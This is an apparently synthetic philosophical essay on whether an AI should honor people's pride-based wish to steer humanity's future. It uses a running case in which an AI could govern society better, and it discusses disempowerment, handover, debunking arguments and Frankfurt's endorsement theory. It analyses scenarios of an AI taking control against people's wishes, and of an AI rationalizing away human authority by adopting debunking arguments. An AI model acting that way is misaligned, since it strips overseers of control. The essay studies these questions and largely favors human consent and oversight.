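# Knowing that the wish for humans to author their future comes from pride, and keeping it: what an aligned AI should honor

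## The wish that humans decide their future, and people who know it comes from pride

The authorship wish is the wish that humans, and not AI systems, decide the course of humanity's future, even if things go somewhat less well as a result. The wish matters because AI systems may come to make better decisions than humans do, for instance about medicine or war, and people would then have to choose between getting better decisions and making their own. An older problem in philosophy is what to do with a desire after learning that it has an unflattering cause. That problem applies to the authorship wish if the wish comes from pride. People who learn this about themselves may accept it and still want to keep the wish, and it is then unclear what an AI that serves them ought to do.

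### The running case

Suppose an AI could steer society by setting budgets, writing laws, directing research and settling disputes between states. If it does, people fare as well as they possibly can, and that future scores 1.0. If humans steer, with the AI as an adviser they often ignore, people fare worse, and that future scores 0.7. The missing 0.3 consists of ordinary losses, such as a disease that lasts forty years longer than it had to, or a war the AI would have prevented. Both scores measure how well people's lives go. They exclude any value there may be in humans doing the steering themselves, because including it would settle by arithmetic whether humans should steer.

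The people in the case know both scores and believe them, and they choose to steer their own future. Someone then shows them good evidence that they chose this out of pride, because they could not bear to come second. Humans have been the cleverest creatures on the planet throughout recorded history, and the thought of living well under a cleverer manager stings, much as it stings to report to a colleague you trained. The people accept the evidence, but they still want to keep the wish and to steer.

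The case leaves out several difficulties that would be serious in practice. The AI is honest, the forecasts are right, and the people all agree, so nobody has to ask how many dissenters would be too many. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes something near the 1.0 future when she explains "handover", the word in AI circles for deliberately transferring authority over society's direction from humans to AI. She calls people after a handover "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer direct. She also doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence firmly enough to give it such power. Her doubt is reasonable, but the case has to exclude it because people who distrusted the AI could turn down the 1.0 out of caution, whether or not they were proud.

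### Losing influence over the future

In November 2026, people who build AI were arguing about a version of this choice. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any human) and think that in many cases it should. Executives at rival companies objected, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes continued human control as part of the company's core belief.

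Humans could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small steps could leave humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", without any AI seizing power. At present, it argues, humans keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what they want partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly, less visibly, because these systems need them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an economy needs workers, whose pay has made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, a firm that insists on human judgment becomes less competitive than one that does not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say in how it is run.

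Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may stay prosperous, living on capital income or a universal basic income, but have a shrinking part in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but remain marginal in the states around them. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends it chose.

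The 1.0 future is relative disempowerment without the danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the loss of human influence as alarming mainly because economies and states drift away from what people want once people can no longer influence them, perhaps as far as human extinction. The running case rules out that drift, so any complaint people still have at 1.0 is about losing influence itself.

### What the wish is a wish for

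Someone who only wants good outcomes takes the 1.0 without hesitating. Mills gives an argument for doing so and attributes the thinking behind it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others. The argument is that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, and once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational too. (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei denies wanting to surrender human free will to AI.) Yet Mills reports that Amodei has also said people will in many cases "want to stay in charge" although they decide less well than an AI would. That remark describes the authorship wish on a small scale, because these people want to stay in charge even though their decisions are worse. If their decisions weren't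 worse, staying in charge could be just a means to good results.

Fear of a bad AI gives people a reason to keep control only while the fear lasts. OpenAI's statement mixes this fear with the authorship wish. Its signatories, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They add that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Someone who fears the AI could sign that statement, and so could someone who would refuse even a perfect ruler. Only the second person has the authorship wish, and only that person still objects in the running case, where the AI is safe.

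Wanting credit is harder to tell apart from wanting authorship, especially when pride is the cause. Suppose the AI steered in secret and let people believe that the 1.0 was their own work. People who wanted credit would have it, but those who wanted authorship would not have what they wanted, although they would never find out. So a wish can come from pride without being a wish to feel proud, just as a child can take up the piano out of envy of a sister and then simply want to play well.

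*Does meaning require authorship?* comes close to the same distinction. It argues that for many people, meaning comes from being a cause and not just from enjoying the results, and that they fear humans will be "only its audience" when AI makes history. Its examples, a scientist who wants to make the discovery and a teacher who wants to shape the next generation, are personal, but the wish for humans to author their future is collective. One person's share in steering humanity is about one part in eight billion, so someone who has the wish wants *us* to decide and can hardly be after a large part for himself.

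Deciding also differs from doing. According to Castro, Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. People could hand over every such task and keep their authorship, as long as they still chose which drugs to look for and where the roads should go. Kulveit and colleagues give reason to doubt that people would keep it for long, since in their account humans keep much of their influence because their work is needed.

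In the running case, the wish comes from pride by stipulation, like the two scores, and nobody has to believe that it does in real life. People who defend human control in public give other grounds. Amodei appeals to legitimacy and self-determination, which he says society should never trade for efficiency or security. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to Genesis, where God gives humanity dominion over the earth. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, came closer to invoking rank in an October 2026 lecture. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Primacy means coming first, and a suspicious listener will hear pride in it, but a choice of word is poor evidence of a motive. Culture presumably plays a part as well,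 since Kulveit and colleagues remark that the modern Western regard for individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures for most of history. The real wish probably has several causes at once. The running case uses a single, unflattering cause because nobody would hold a respectable one against the wish.

### Preferences, endorsements and explanations

A first-order preference is about the world or one's own actions, such as wanting to look at one's phone during dinner. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have or how to combine them, such as wanting not to want the phone, or wanting one's plans for the year to take priority over one's mood at the table. The wish that humans decide their future is a first-order preference, since it concerns who runs the world. The wish to keep that wish is a meta-preference.

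Endorsement is a meta-preference for keeping a preference one already has. A man who supports his father's football club, and is glad to be a supporter, endorses his loyalty. Endorsement takes more than a lack of objection. Most people who like the color blue have never considered whether to go on liking it, so they neither endorse nor reject the preference.

A debunking explanation is an account of an attitude's origin that is meant to give us less reason to hold the attitude. Take a diner who prefers the more expensive of two wines, then learns that both glasses came from the same bottle. The price produced the preference, and the diner will probably stop paying extra. The football supporter's loyalty can be given a debunking explanation too, since he would support the other team if his father had grown up two miles to the east. He knows this and still goes to the matches. The people in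 the running case are in the same position, but with much more at stake.

An aligned AI acts on the values or decisions of the people it serves. This definition leaves open what the AI should do when those conflict. For example, someone who has sworn off potato chips might tell their AI shopping assistant to order some at eleven at night. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to AI. Their definition is clear enough for their purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should order the chips, which the person both wants and wants not to want. The people in the running case want their lives to go well and also want to decide their own future, and no AI can maximize both. The dispute is over which of their attitudes should count.

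### Three questions, and two senses of "honor"

People who ask whether the endorsement settles the matter may be asking whether the wish really belongs to those who hold it or was merely absorbed, whether it is a good wish to have, or whether an AI must act on it.

Whether a wish is good, whether it is the person's own, and whether others should act on it are separate questions. An old man who cuts his son out of his will from spite has a bad wish that is entirely his own, and a lawyer may still be right to draw up the will. A student who starts giving blood because a campaign played on her guilt has a good wish, but it may not be fully hers. A woman's wish that her neighbor would repaint his fence can be her own and in excellent taste without obliging him to do it. So an argument that pride makes the wish for humans to decide their future unworthy doesn't settle what an AI should do about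 it, and neither does an argument that the wish is authentic.

Honoring a wish can mean giving it weight when choosing on someone's behalf, or leaving the choice to that person. A daughter who picks a care home for a father with advanced dementia can give weight to his love of the sea and may still choose a place inland with better nurses. If her father's mind is sound, he picks the home, and she can only advise him about the nurses.

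In the running case, suppose the AI gives the wish weight by adding a value *w* to the human-steered future because people want to steer. That future is then worth 0.7 + *w*, and humans steer only if *w* is greater than 0.3. At *w* = 0.2 the total is 0.9, so the AI takes over even though it has taken the wish into account. At *w* = 0.4 humans steer, but only with the AI's permission, since it chose *w* and did the sum. This is awkward for the authorship wish in particular because it is a wish about who chooses, whereas the father's love of the sea has nothing to do with who picks the care home. An AI that leaves the choice to people needs no value for *w*. The people then have sovereignty, which is the final say over a matter whatever the quality of one's reasons, and they get the future worth 0.7.

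### The positions

Debunkers hold that the wish deserves less weight, or none, once people see that it comes from pride. One reply draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory of endorsement, on which a desire becomes a person's own when the person stands behind it, wherever it started. Critics of that reply suspect that the endorsement also comes from pride and so gives the wish little support. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, would weigh endorsement alongside other considerations in what he calls preference synthesis, which combines a person's conflicting preferences and meta-preferences into a single utility function (a numerical score for every outcome). Advocates of idealized reflection ask what people would want if they were better informed and had thought longer under good conditions. Skeptics about all such procedures point out that an AI that works out what people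 want has already taken over part of the decision. Those who start from a right to decide think the pride and the endorsement are both irrelevant, because the choice belongs to the people whatever their motives.

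## What tracing the wish to pride does and does not undermine

A surgeon of sixty-eight insists on doing a difficult operation herself, although a younger colleague loses fewer patients. Someone shows her that she insists out of pride. She thinks it over, agrees, and says she will operate anyway. This does not reassure the patient, who wanted to know which surgeon was better. Her pride would have made her insist whether or not she was the better surgeon, and her decision to operate anyway shows only that she is comfortable with her pride.

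Debunkers think the people in the running case are like that surgeon. Proud creatures would want to steer their own future whether or not doing so was good, so their wanting it is no sign that it is good. Granting the wish also harms others, because the longer-lasting disease in the missing 0.3 will kill some people who are born after the decision and never agreed to it. On this view, endorsing the wish doesn't help, because people can approve of their vanity as easily as they can act on it, and pride may have produced the approval too. Debunkers conclude that an AI should give the wish no weight.

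### An argument about beliefs

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces arguments of this kind to two premises and a conclusion. With the running case filled in, they are:

1. Pride explains why people believe that it is good for humans to decide their own future.
2. Pride is an "off-track" process, meaning one that does not guide people toward the truth.
3. Therefore people are not justified in believing that it is good for humans to decide their own future.

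Premise 2 seems easy to accept. Kahane's plainest example of an off-track process is flipping a coin to decide what to believe, and he counts vanity among the common ones. Another example is the bias of a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. Once she notices the bias, she no longer has grounds for thinking he behaved well on a particular occasion, though he may have.

Premise 1 is true only if pride explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have turned to physics if he had been a better musician, and that this does not count against relativity. He also discusses a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease may have led Marx to look for reasons, and if he found good ones, his belief came to rest on them. It would be different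 if the disease had also determined which reasons he found convincing. People who first wanted to steer out of pride could likewise find good reasons later, but those in the running case offer none and just want to keep the wish.

Debunking a belief can remove its justification, but this doesn't show that the belief is false, so it establishes less than debunkers would like. Still, Kahane thinks debunking does the most damage to beliefs that rest on intuition alone, as beliefs about what is good in itself seem to. The belief that human authorship is good apart from its results is one of these. Debunkers are therefore right that once people know their wish to author the future comes from pride, they can't expect their own conviction to persuade anyone else that human authorship is good.

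A debunker who traces the authorship wish to pride can dismiss it and still believe that pain is bad. Pride is a psychological explanation, of the sort people give for each other's vanity every day, and Kahane accepts such explanations. But if the debunker adds that pride is suspect because it evolved for winning status, the same argument applies equally well to the fear of death. It also threatens the 1.0 future, whose score depends on the belief that pain and early death are bad. Kahane puts beliefs about pleasure and pain among the most obvious candidates for evolutionary debunking, and he doubts that anyone can use evolution to debunk one value without debunking the rest.

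### What is left when the target is a desire

The authorship wish is a desire, and desires aren't true or false. Someone who supports a football club because his father did need not believe that it is the best club, so he may have no belief to debunk. Kahane describes the same limit for attitudes to time, such as preferring that a pain be in the past. On his account, a debunking explanation can show only that people are unjustified in *believing* that the attitude is justified, not that the attitude itself is unjustified.

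Whether the pride matters to an AI then depends on why the AI was counting the wish. It might treat the wish as evidence that human authorship is valuable. Suppose the AI thinks authorship is worth either 0.5 or nothing, at even odds, and that people would be three times as likely to want it if it were valuable. The wish then raises the probability that authorship is valuable to 75 percent, so human steering comes to 0.7 + 0.375, or 1.075, which beats the 1.0 for AI steering. If the AI then learns that pride would have produced the wish in either case, the probability drops back to 50 percent, the total drops to 0.95, and the AI should take over. But the debunking explanation removes only the support that the wish had added. It returns the AI to its original even odds and doesn't show that human authorship is worth nothing.

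An AI might instead give the wish weight simply because people have it, as a waiter brings fish to whoever ordered fish. Tracing the wish to pride doesn't remove that reason to honor it. Debunkers need a further premise, for instance that an AI should honor only those wishes that people are justified in thinking good. If that premise applied to every wish, an AI should not honor the football supporter's wish for a season ticket or most people's wishes to pursue their hobbies. The premise is more plausible if it covers only wishes that place a heavy burden on other people, like the surgeon's. But then the objection is to the burden, and pride has little to do with it. If the surgeon insisted on operating out of religious duty instead, her patient would face the same risk and the hospital would have the same reason to stop her.

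### Four ways a wish can come from pride

Pride may have led people to believe, falsely, that humans judge better than any machine could, and they may want humans to decide for that reason. The explanation then undermines the wish by correcting the belief, as it did for the diner with the two glasses of wine. Endorsing the wish doesn't rescue it. A man with an infection can wholeheartedly endorse his wish for a homeopathic pill, but he wants the pill in order to get well, and it won't cure him. Any procedure that collects people's preferences, including Armstrong's, needs some way to handle the ones that rest on mistakes. Much real support for human control may rest on this kind of mistake. The people in the running case are different, because they believe both scores and want to steer anyway.

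People may instead want authorship as a means to feeling or looking important. A constitutional monarch signs every bill and appears on the coins while ministers run the country. An AI could offer humanity a similar position, with signing ceremonies and a score of 1.0. People who wanted only importance should accept, so those who refuse probably wanted something else. For people who wanted only the feeling, an illusion of authorship would do as well, although the honest AI of the running case could not supply one. If importance is all people want, the explanation defeats their claim to authorship but leaves a wish to feel important, which an AI may still have reason to satisfy. People can endorse that wish too, but their endorsement would not make authorship an end in itself.

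A little evidence suggests that some people need only a small part in shaping a result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do, unless they can have some small effect on the result. Even a small effect is real, so the finding doesn't show that people would settle for the illusion of one.

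A third possibility is that pride started the wish but no longer sustains it. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy. In his example, a man who came to love the sea while earning his living as a sailor still longs for it years later, when he is a rich banker in a city. Learning that he first went to sea for the wages gives him no reason to stop longing for it. If the wish for authorship is like his, tracing it to pride removes the wish's value as evidence but doesn't undermine the wish itself. Endorsement can help here, if it can help anywhere, because the wish doesn't depend on a false belief or serve a further goal.

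Finally, the wish could still depend on pride, so that people would stop wanting to author their future if they stopped being proud. That dependence alone doesn't make the wish defective. Parents would stop wanting to see their children if they stopped loving them, and nobody thinks less of their wish because of it. Debunkers have to argue that pride is a worse thing to depend on than love.

### When pride is fitting

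Philosophers have judged pride less harshly than preachers have. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume describes it as a pleasure in oneself that comes from something good and closely connected to oneself. Everyone at a feast can enjoy the food, for example, but only the host is proud of it. Hume thought the good thing also has to be fairly rare, since people are seldom proud of their health when so many others are healthy too. He considered well-founded pride part of a good character, as long as the person was polite enough to hide it.

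Gabriele Taylor builds on Hume's account in *Pride, Shame, and Guilt* (1985). She holds that a proud person believes that something desirable belongs to her and makes her worth more. These beliefs can be wrong, which suggests that pride is misplaced if the thing isn't good, isn't hers, or doesn't reflect on her in the way she thinks.

Humanity's pride in being the cleverest thing on the planet fails this test as soon as something cleverer arrives. Its pride in having run its own affairs does better, just as a host can be proud of the dinner he cooked even if a caterer would have cooked a better one. Humans wrote the constitutions and eradicated smallpox, though they also started the wars, and the arrival of a better manager wouldn't change who did these things.

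This matters for premise 2 of the debunking argument. Fitting pride responds to whether a thing is good and whether it is one's own, so it is not wholly off-track. The argument therefore works only if the pride is misplaced, as it is in the running case. These people chose to steer when they could not bear to come second, so their pride is in a rank they no longer hold. Even so, misplaced pride can lead people to want something worth having, as when medieval towns built cathedrals to outdo their neighbors.

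### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to separate a taste for control from a false belief in one's own ability. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and asked them how likely each was to succeed. Based on those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions, but the participants did so in 64.9 percent. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

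An earlier working paper of the same title (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) describes the procedure and reports slightly different results. Participants, most of them students, looked at each question for fifteen seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer, not yet knowing that they would bet. A winning bet paid $20. When betting, they saw only their own two estimates, so anyone who picked the lower one was knowingly giving up money. Each question was equally likely to appear on either side of the bet, so people with accurate beliefs and no preference for control would have bet on themselves half the time. The participants did so in 59.9 percent of 813 choices. Overconfidence explained about two-thirds of the excess, and a preference for control explained the rest. If real-world support for human control divides in roughly this way, most of it rests on a false belief and would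 disappear if that belief were corrected. The paper adds that overconfidence plainly makes people worse off when it loses them money, but that it is unclear whether paying for control does.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had one participant, the principal, either keep a decision or pass it to another, the agent. Whoever decides picks one of two projects and chooses and pays for an effort level between 0 and 100. That level is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let the agent decide, and she does best by naming the level at which she doesn't mind who decides. Later she sees the odds and payoffs of keeping the decision and of passing it on at that level as two plain lotteries, with no decision attached. She states the smallest sure payment she would take in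 place of each. If she cares only about payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), who repeated the experiment, give an example. A principal chooses an effort of 60 for herself and requires at least 40 from the agent before she will delegate. Deciding for herself gives her a 60 percent chance of 144 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, which averages 112. Delegating at the minimum gives her a 40 percent chance of 140 and a 60 percent chance of 100, which averages 116. If she is neutral about risk, she treats 112 points with control as equal to 116 without it, so control is worth 4 points to her, or about 3.6 percent of 112. Bartling and colleagues found that participants valued control for its own sake, and Buffat and colleagues found a very similar result for the individuals they tested.

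*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) is the largest and newest of these studies. The researchers first found two lotteries that a participant liked equally, so that choosing between them could bring no gain. They then asked what the participant would pay to make the choice instead of having someone else make it. The average across 1,422 people was 5.0 percent of the lotteries' expected value, though only 53.8 percent would pay to choose, and 27.1 percent would pay *not* to. When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person, the average fell by half. That is roughly what one would expect if pride were involved, since a coin toss doesn't put another person above the participant. But people may also dislike being at another person's mercy, and the researchers did not set out to measure pride. The result also doesn't show whether people would react to an AI as they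 do to a person or as they do to a coin.

Very little of this applies to a civilization. The participants risked only a few dollars of their own money, while a civilization's choice also affects other people's grandchildren. Each participant had full control of a small matter, but a citizen who wants humanity to steer gets only a tiny share of control over a very large one. Comparing the premium of 5 or 15 percent with the missing 0.3 also doesn't show that people would accept the AI's offer, because the premium is a share of lottery winnings and the 0.3 is made up of wars and diseases.

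Buffat and colleagues did test groups, but only pairs. Pairs who communicated well and agreed easily put little or no value on keeping control. Pairs who quarreled valued it about five times as much, and about twice as much as individuals did. Humanity looks more like the pairs who quarreled. But the experimenters did not assign anyone to quarrel, so a third factor, such as stubbornness, could have caused both the quarreling and the attachment to control. The experiments make it plausible that some people value deciding for its own sake. But experiments of this kind can't show whether deciding is worth what those people would pay, because that is a question about value.

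### Whether value depends on what people want

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that how far an attitude's origins undermine it depends on what value is. Realists about value hold that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Street points out that natural selection has greatly influenced our attitudes. Creatures that took danger as a reason to approach would have died early, and creatures that cared for their offspring left more descendants.

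Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, most of our judgments about value are probably wrong, because only a remarkable coincidence would make them right. If there is a relation because selection favored ancestors who could grasp the truth about value, realists are making a scientific claim. Street thinks it is a poor one, because it is simpler to suppose that we value caring for our children because such care helped children survive. She concludes that realism is false and that value depends on our attitudes. On that view, evolution did not push our attitudes away from the truth about value, because that truth does not exist independently of them.

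The same division applies to pride. If the worth of human authorship is an independent fact, people can be wrong about it, and a wish that came from pride is no reason to think they are right. If its worth depends on their attitudes, the wish helps give authorship its worth, whatever caused the wish. Kahane draws the awkward conclusion that debunking arguments work only against people who believe in independent facts about value. A debunker who wants to discredit the wish for authorship therefore has to show first that there are such facts.

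Even if we reject realism, a wish's origin can still count against it. On one view that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something only if she would still judge so in reflective equilibrium, that is, after adjusting her judgments until they fit together. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If well-informed reflection would lead her to drop this belief because of facts about how it evolved, those facts count against it even on this view. Likewise, people who despise vanity in others and care a great deal about the disease may find that the authorship wish doesn't fit with the rest of what they care about. Its origin then matters because of their other attitudes.

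### What an AI should do with a debunking argument

Dale and Saad ask what evolutionary debunking means for AI alignment, and much of what they say also applies to pride. The answer depends partly on what the AI is supposed to be aligned with. If the target is what people prefer, debunking matters when people want it to, for instance because they prefer to revise their values in light of the best evidence. The people in the running case have seen the evidence and kept the wish, so an AI with this target has no grounds for overruling them. If the target is what is truly good, debunking can rule out some candidate goods or change how much each one counts.

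If the target is set by a procedure, such as adding up everyone's preferences, debunking can affect whose preferences go in. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure might leave out preferences that come from discredited beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. They also imagine a case in which humans are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation open to their ancestors. A debunker could describe the authorship wish as the same favoritism, since it reserves the future for one's own kind. The charge would be stronger if the AI in the running case wanted a say for its own sake, but as the case stands, the downsides of human steering fall on humans.

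Getting an AI to respond well to debunking arguments is a separate problem, and Dale and Saad argue that none of the usual training methods solves it. An AI can learn by imitating people, but experts on debunking disagree, so there is no agreed behavior to imitate. Inferring people's values from their behavior runs into the same shortage of good examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an AI learns to give the kind of answers people prefer, but Dale and Saad would not rest a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary adult reacts to a debunking argument. Splitting the question among many copies of a model doesn't help much either, because the parts depend too much on one another.

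They also describe several ways the training could go wrong. An AI that learns to discard prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might also stop giving special importance to friends and family. It might also look for debunking arguments against whichever of its values are hardest to satisfy, and the authorship wish would be an obvious candidate. An AI that aims to make people's lives go well can reach 1.0 without the wish and only 0.7 with it, so it has a motive to find the pride explanation convincing. And an AI that takes origins seriously may start asking about its own values, which humans chose by methods hardly designed to find the truth.

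For these reasons Dale and Saad think an AI should err toward changing its values too little. A wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one won't make a dangerous AI safe. They would also train the AI to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. In the running example, an AI that thought pride had discredited the wish for humans to author their future would have to ask the people who hold that wish before acting against it, and they would say no.

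Dale and Saad admit that their cautious approach loses much of its appeal where waiting is itself dangerous, as in combat or on a highway. In the running case, lives are lost every year that people keep steering. Still, they can hand over control next year if they change their minds, whereas after a handover they can get it back only if the AI agrees.

Dale and Saad themselves propose a parliament of AIs with different training or instructions, so that an argument that misled one would probably not mislead them all. Only the parliament as a whole could act, and only with a high level of agreement. Human overseers could replace members or veto decisions. Dale and Saad suggest a test of the idea but report no results from it. The test uses three copies of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. One argues as a utilitarian (who judges acts by how much well-being they produce), one as a deontologist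 (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results), and one from common sense. Experimenters give all three made-up evidence that humans think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The test requires only one of them to vote against the killing.

A parliament like this would probably keep the wish for human authorship, since at least one member is likely to doubt that pride discredits it. But a rule that requires wide agreement for any change protects the existing arrangement. One stubborn member can therefore keep humans in control, or stop them from regaining control if an AI already has it.

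## Frankfurt's view that endorsement makes a desire one's own

Harry Frankfurt asked whether a desire belongs to the person who has it, while debunkers ask whether people should trust a wish that came from pride. People who learn that pride makes them want to steer humanity's future might also wonder whether that desire is their own, as a man might wonder whether his desire for a third drink is really his.

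Frankfurt set out the view that people make a desire their own by endorsing it in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprints that essay with his own "Free Agency" (1975), the source of the best-known objection to Frankfurt's view.

### Wanting to want

A dog can want its dinner, which Frankfurt calls a first-order desire. He thought that only humans have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as wanting to be less interested in food.

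A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but not to take it, and he may make sure he can't get any. By contrast, a man at his desk who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate wants that desire to be his *will*, Frankfurt's term for the desire that actually moves a person to act. Frankfurt calls the wish for a certain desire to be one's will a second-order volition.

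Someone might be fond of the wish for humans to author their future, as some emigrants are fond of being homesick, and happily keep it while an AI ran the world. The AI would not frustrate any second-order volition of hers, because she doesn't want the wish to move her to act. The people in the running case want both to keep the wish and to steer their future. They want the wish to move them, so their endorsement is a second-order volition.

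Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. It may be clever at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it. He thought that animals and small children are wantons, and that adults sometimes are. He held that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a bit stipulative, since an adult without them would presumably still be a person, but nothing about the authorship wish depends on this claim.

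Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving to show what difference second-order volitions make. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. He wants his desire to stay off the drug to be his will, and by wanting this he sides with that desire and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore truthfully say he takes the drug against his will, although the craving is in his own head. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be an addict, and if his craving weakened he would do what he could to bring it back.

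Among Frankfurt's addicts, the willing one most resembles people who endorse a wish that came from pride. Frankfurt denies that this addict's *will* is free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But the addict still takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, distinguishes here between being able to have a different will and having the will one wants. If, as debunkers object, pride would have made people want to steer their future in any case, then people may be unable to will otherwise, but they can still have the will they want.

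### Why the cause of a desire does not matter

Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them through repeated choices. Frankfurt (2005) rejects this in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*. In his view, a person becomes responsible for a trait by *taking* responsibility for it, which means accepting it as part of herself, whether or not she produced it.

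Producing a trait in oneself is also not enough to make it one's own. Suppose a man learned to sneer when he was at school because it made him popular, and has been trying to stop ever since. He is to blame for having started. But if he has really renounced the habit and still lets out a sneer at dinner, Frankfurt would say that he does so against his will.

Behind this is the thought that nobody designs her life from scratch. The causes of what we want go back to before we were born, so if an unchosen cause made a desire alien, nobody would have any desires of her own. Frankfurt's main example is the love of life. He notes that people endure great suffering to stay alive without first looking for a reason to. He presumes that natural selection gave us this love, yet it is hard to think of a desire that is more fully ours. He also says that love in general "can have anything as its cause".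 Parents don't usually love their children because they have noticed that the children are exceptional, but see them as valuable because they love them. If love can have any cause, a lasting attachment to human authorship can presumably start from pride.

Frankfurt thought this holds even when other people interfere. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks the addict and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who simultaneously flick separate switches for the same lamp are each fully responsible for the light. So even if a government had cultivated human pride for its own purposes, people who endorsed the resulting wish would still own it.

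The argument shows that some unchosen causes must be harmless, since otherwise no desire would be anyone's own, but it doesn't show that all of them are. Watson raises the case of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to be content with their rank. Its citizens may have the wills they want, but few readers would want that kind of freedom. Some philosophers therefore add conditions on how a person came to endorse a desire, but Frankfurt did not.

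### Four people with the same wish

Suppose four people in the running case all want humans to steer, believe the scores of 1.0 and 0.7, and accept that their wish comes from pride. They differ only in their attitude toward having that wish.

Edith endorses the wish. She wants it to move her when she votes on the AI's offer, so by the 1971 theory it is hers. She doesn't need a good reason for this, because Frankfurt allows that people may be capricious, even irresponsible, in forming second-order volitions. In his later work he would add that Edith *cares* about human authorship. She would mind losing the wish, and would try to revive it if she caught herself growing indifferent to who runs the world. Someone with an idle urge to flick a crumb off the table, by contrast, may be willing to act on it but wouldn't mind if the urge went away.

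Rory wants to be rid of his wish for humans to author their future. He is hurt by coming second and ashamed of being hurt, so he resembles the unwilling addict. Frankfurt denies that having a desire gives a person even a weak reason to satisfy it, as many philosophers think. He says it gives the person only the problem of whether to accept the desire or disown it. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill his beloved son. He would be horrified, and he thinks it would be absurd to say that he had a weak reason to kill him which stronger reasons outweighed, because he would have no reason at all. Likewise, an AI should not give Rory's wish any weight merely because he has it.

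The wish can still make Rory miserable, which gives him a reason to do something about it. Watson notes that a man can get relief from an unwelcome desire by satisfying it or by getting rid of it some other way, such as with tranquilizers or cold showers. An AI trying to spare Rory pain could help him stop minding who is in charge.

Nora wants humans to steer and has never asked herself whether to go on wanting it, even after hearing about the pride. By the 1971 theory she is a wanton about this wish, so it is neither hers in the way that Edith's is nor alien to her in the way that Rory's is to him. But in the 2004 lectures on which his 2005 text is based, Frankfurt says that people are identified with most of what goes on in their minds by default, and that they may consent to it in "weary resignation" as well as with approval. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, identification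 here means acceptance, and a person can identify with a desire she doesn't approve of. If Nora is content to let the wish influence her, the later Frankfurt would call it hers, although she doesn't endorse it. This matters because many people are probably more like Nora than like Edith.

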